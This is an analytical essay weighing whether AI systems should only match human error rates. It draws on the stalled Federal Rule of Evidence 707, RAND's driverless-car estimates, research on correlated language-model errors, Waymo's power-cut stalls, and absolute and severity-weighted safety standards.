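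Rule 707 may never take effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the original draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commentators later said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already seeing machine-generated evidence, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its revised draft and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

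The rule was also missing from the proposals sent out for comment in August, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa lists in its *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). It does not appear to have released a new version of Rule 707 since, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. When AI output is offered without an expert, federal judges must still apply the existing rules, which require proof that a process "produces an accurate result" but set a lower standard than Rule 702.

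## Arguments for and against the human standard

Surveys and statutes show what people demand of machines, but not whether those demands are reasonable. Defenders of the parity standard argue that people die when deployment is delayed and that it is unfair to ask more of machines than of people. Most critics accept that human performance matters but deny that matching it is enough.

### The cost of waiting

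The argument from delay runs as follows:

1. If an AI system does not do a job, a fallible person will.
2. A system that errs no more than that person does no extra harm.
3. Waiting for a better system prolongs the harm that people cause.
4. Regulators should therefore allow the system as soon as it matches people.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying driverless cars. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improve and how fast people buy them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when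 they are nearly perfect, and people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

Very little of the benefit of releasing self-driving cars early comes from cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers. With about 36,000 road deaths a year, such cars would save about 360 lives a year if they did a tenth of all driving. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save about 26,000. Replacing a person with an equally reliable machine doesn't reduce errors, though it may make a service cheaper or available to more people. The argument for early release therefore depends on whether it makes the system better sooner.

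Kalra and Groves assumed that releasing self-driving cars early helps them improve faster, because the cars learn from the miles they drive. Waymo's record supports a weaker claim. Its cars needed some public driving to improve, but they reached an injury-crash rate far below the human one after covering less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. Regulators can therefore allow a small fleet to learn without approving mass sales. Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving company, and states that neither the spouse nor his employers influenced the work.

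The first premise is also weaker outside driving. Someone who can't consult a chatbot may use a search engine, ask a pharmacist or wait a day. A developer who delays a model by three months may be able to release a much better one.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the best-known argument about fairness. They were writing about explanations, not error rates. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning before rejecting it:

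1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. The worry is therefore a mistake.

There is good evidence for the first premise. People in the choice-blindness experiments, for example, explained choices they had never made. The second premise is harder to defend. A hospital can't directly inspect how a doctor reached a decision, but it can require a developer to keep logs, rerun a case with one detail changed and let outsiders test the program. If a program can easily be inspected in ways that a person can't, there is a reason to hold the program to a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

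Likewise, demanding a lower error rate from a machine than from a person is unfair only if their errors are alike in every way that matters. The main objections to parity are all based on ways their errors may differ.

### Errors that nobody catches

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that institutions have spent centuries learning to catch human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Schneier and Sanders argue that these checks work because human errors are fairly predictable. People tend to go wrong at the edge of their knowledge, make several mistakes on the same topic, do worse when tired and often admit that they don't know. They write that a language model's mistakes are scattered across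 topics, and that the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

If checks catch a smaller share of a model's errors than of a person's, then the model can make fewer errors and still do more harm. Let $e$ be the error rate and $c$ the share of errors that someone catches in time:

$$\text{residual error rate} = e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose a person errs in 4% of cases and colleagues catch 75% of the errors, so uncaught errors remain in 1% of cases. A model errs in 2% of cases, but the same colleagues catch 40% of its errors, so uncaught errors remain in 1.2% of cases. Although the model errs half as often as the person, the colleagues miss 20% more errors. They would have to catch half of the model's errors for it to match the person.

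Newer evidence weakens part of Schneier and Sanders's description. The best models' confidence is now some guide to whether they are right, and their errors cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave short tasks to people and 18 models. The models averaged 98% on mathematics and algorithms and 83% on images, and the order of difficulty was reversed for people. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Someone who has studied models can therefore predict where they will make mistakes, but a colleague would still not think to look there.

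The best reply is that people can design new checks. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several ways, which would exhaust a person's patience. In law, software could look up every citation in a brief. If such checks raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, the model in the example would leave uncaught errors in 0.6% of cases, well below the person's 1%. The objection is therefore strongest when an organisation installs a model and keeps the checks it designed for people.

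### Copies that fail together

Many checks rely on a second opinion, which only helps if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three human reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault $0.1^3$ = 0.1% of the time. If three copies of a model also miss 10% each, but fail on the same cases, all three miss the same fault 10% of the time. Each copy meets a standard of parity with a human reviewer, but the three copies together let through 100 times as many faults as the three people.

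Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two reviewers err together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With two error rates of 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. For three reviewers, the correlation between pairs gives only a range.

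| Correlation between errors | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, fully independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | at most 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 4.6% to 7.3% |
| 1, identical | 10% | 10% |

Language models' errors are substantially correlated, even between models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, so better models will not necessarily be more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single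 model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine votes carried about as much information as

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so human errors are correlated too, but less so. The human figure is rough, because Kohli drew it from pooled answers without tracking individuals, and an answer counted as wrong if most of 100 people disagreed with it.

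Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear to fail.

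Choosing models from different developers helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to infer whether each model treated a claim as true. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

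Adding a person usually helps more than adding another model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to spot synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, while people's correlation with any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller gap, with correlations of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and a model.

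A defender of parity can answer that correlation does not change the average number of errors. If a million people each ask a chatbot one question, a 2% error rate produces an average of 20,000 wrong answers whether or not the errors are correlated. Shared errors are also easier to fix, because a developer can correct every copy at once, while a doctor who learns from a mistake does not automatically improve other doctors.

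That answer fails when copies of a model are supposed to check each other, when the same people lose out every time, and when many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread over a year. To study the second case, Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Human recruiters would also agree about weak applicants, so the fair baseline is somewhere between 0.3% and 20%.

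### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025, which Slotkin cites as a case of unfair distrust, is also the clearest real example of simultaneous failure. Waymo's cars got stuck because too many sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution that dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller power cuts.

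This kind of queue breaks down suddenly. If staff can answer 100 requests an hour, 90 requests an hour cause little delay, but 300 add 200 cars to the backlog every hour. The cars could fail together without misjudging an intersection because they relied on the same small group of people. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called it a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

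SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes at the height of the power cut, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to move the car. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

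Human drivers also clogged the streets on the evening of the power cut, which Waymo blames for most of the gridlock. But unlike human drivers, robotaxis can all end up waiting for the same helpline. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of them stopping in an earthquake, flood or fire, when blocked roads would do the most harm.

Because its cars run identical software, Waymo was able to send the whole fleet an update on how to handle power cuts. The cars then had trouble in other unusual conditions. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July led the mayor to ask for statewide emergency standards. In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways over an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop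 driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company as linking the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters". A day later, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had blocked traffic on flooded streets. An update can fix a known problem across the fleet, but all the cars remain exposed to problems that nobody has found yet.

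### Who is harmed and who answers for it

An overall error rate can fall while some people become less safe, including people like the patient in the delayed ambulance, who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would injure 25 people in cars and 35 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 40%, but injuries to pedestrians would rise by 75%. Pedestrians could reasonably object to being put at greater risk to make other people safer.

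Someone who cares only about total harm would answer that most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others, so nearly everyone gains. This is less convincing for people who never ride in cars, or for patients from a group whose illnesses a program often misses. Regulators could require a system to perform as well as humans do for each affected group, but small groups produce few cases to test this with. So far, there is little sign in Waymo's crash record that harm has shifted to cyclists.

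Accountability raises a similar problem. A driver who injures someone may have to pay damages, lose their licence or go to prison. After a machine's error, the developer, the operator and the user may each blame the others. If nobody is held responsible for the error, the victim gets less redress and the company has less reason to prevent the next one, even if the machine makes errors only as often as people do.

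Critics of this argument can point out that a large company can pay damages more easily than most drivers, and that lawmakers can decide in advance who is liable. Lawyers who file invented citations remain responsible for them whichever chatbot they used. The gap is therefore a matter of law, not an unavoidable feature of machines, but closing it also requires information from companies. Waymo apologised for the power-cut disruption at a city hearing in March 2026, but SFCTA reports that the company's representatives would not disclose how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote worker. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company was similarly reticent at a state regulator's conference in January, where it acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed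 emergency vehicles.

### When people set too low a standard

A standard of parity with humans also carries over the flaws in current practice. Drink, fatigue, haste and poor procedure cause many human errors, and most of these causes are avoidable. If a standard should reflect what is achievable, then one set at the current error rate allows avoidable harm. Physicians initially miss about 62% of spinal abscesses, for example, and few patients would accept a program because it missed the same share.

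But rejecting that program does nothing for the patients whom physicians miss. If the program costs less or is available at night, using it may be better than waiting for a better one. The objection is more persuasive against parity as a permanent goal than against parity as a condition for first use. A regulator could approve a system that matches people and require it to improve by a fixed date. By contrast, the non-inferiority trials discussed earlier require each new program only to come close to the last, so performance could decline from one program to the next.

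### Standards that do not depend on people

Aviation regulators hold an aircraft's systems to an absolute target rather than asking whether they fail less often than a pilot. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators generally take to mean that each such failure happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For comparison, there is about one death on American roads every 3 million vehicle hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph.

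An absolute target does not get easier when people do badly, but it can be impossible to test. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure. At 30 mph that is 90 billion miles, more than 300 times what Waymo has driven. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both systems, the rate rises to once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target. Correlated errors therefore undermine the calculation that makes such targets workable, and nobody can yet calculate a language model's failure rate from its parts.

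British health and safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 mining case, courts have taken this to mean that employers must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If an extra check on a medical program costs £1 per patient and prevents one serious error in every 10,000 patients, each serious error prevented costs £10,000. A hospital would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate, even if the program already outperformed doctors. This rule addresses the complaint that the human standard is too low, because the duty to reduce risk continues after a system passes that standard. But the rule is vague. Companies know most about what a precaution would cost and have an interest in exaggerating it, so enforcing the rule requires inspectors who can check their estimates.

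Severity-weighted scoring still compares models with people, but it measures harm instead of counting errors. In the example of the person and the model, suppose one in 10 of the person's uncaught errors is serious, compared with one in 20 of the model's.

| Per 1,000 cases | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 40 | 20 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 10 | 12 |
| Serious errors among those | 1 | 0.6 |
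| Harm if a serious error counts as 5 minor ones | 14 | 14.4 |
| Harm if a serious error counts as 10 minor ones | 19 | 17.4 |

The model makes fewer errors than humans do, but more that nobody catches. Which does more total harm depends on how much weight serious errors get relative to minor ones. The two are equal when one serious error counts as six minor ones. Patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about the weight, so whoever does the scoring should publish it and show whether a different one would change the result.

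A regulator can also judge the person, machine and checks together. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes the Safe System approach to road safety, which treats drivers' mistakes as inevitable and designs roads and vehicles so that those mistakes do not kill. Applied to AI, this approach would mean measuring the errors that reach a patient, client or passenger, whether a person or the machine made them. That single measurement reflects how often the model errs, how many of its errors people catch, and whether the checkers are prone to the same mistakes.

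An arrangement that combines human and model judgements has to be tested in the form in which it will be used, because it can perform worse than its parts suggest. In the study of AI safety judgements, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. A referee who always knew which to believe would have scored more than ten percentage points higher than either, but no such referee exists. Chen tested four programs that chose which language model should answer each question, and the best achieved less than a tenth of the gain possible with perfect choices.

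A result for a whole system also holds only while its parts stay the same. If Waymo doubled the number of cars for each remote worker, its crash rate on an ordinary day might not change, but the backlog in the next power cut could be much longer. Approval based on such a result would have to specify the staffing as well as the software, and the company would have to disclose both.
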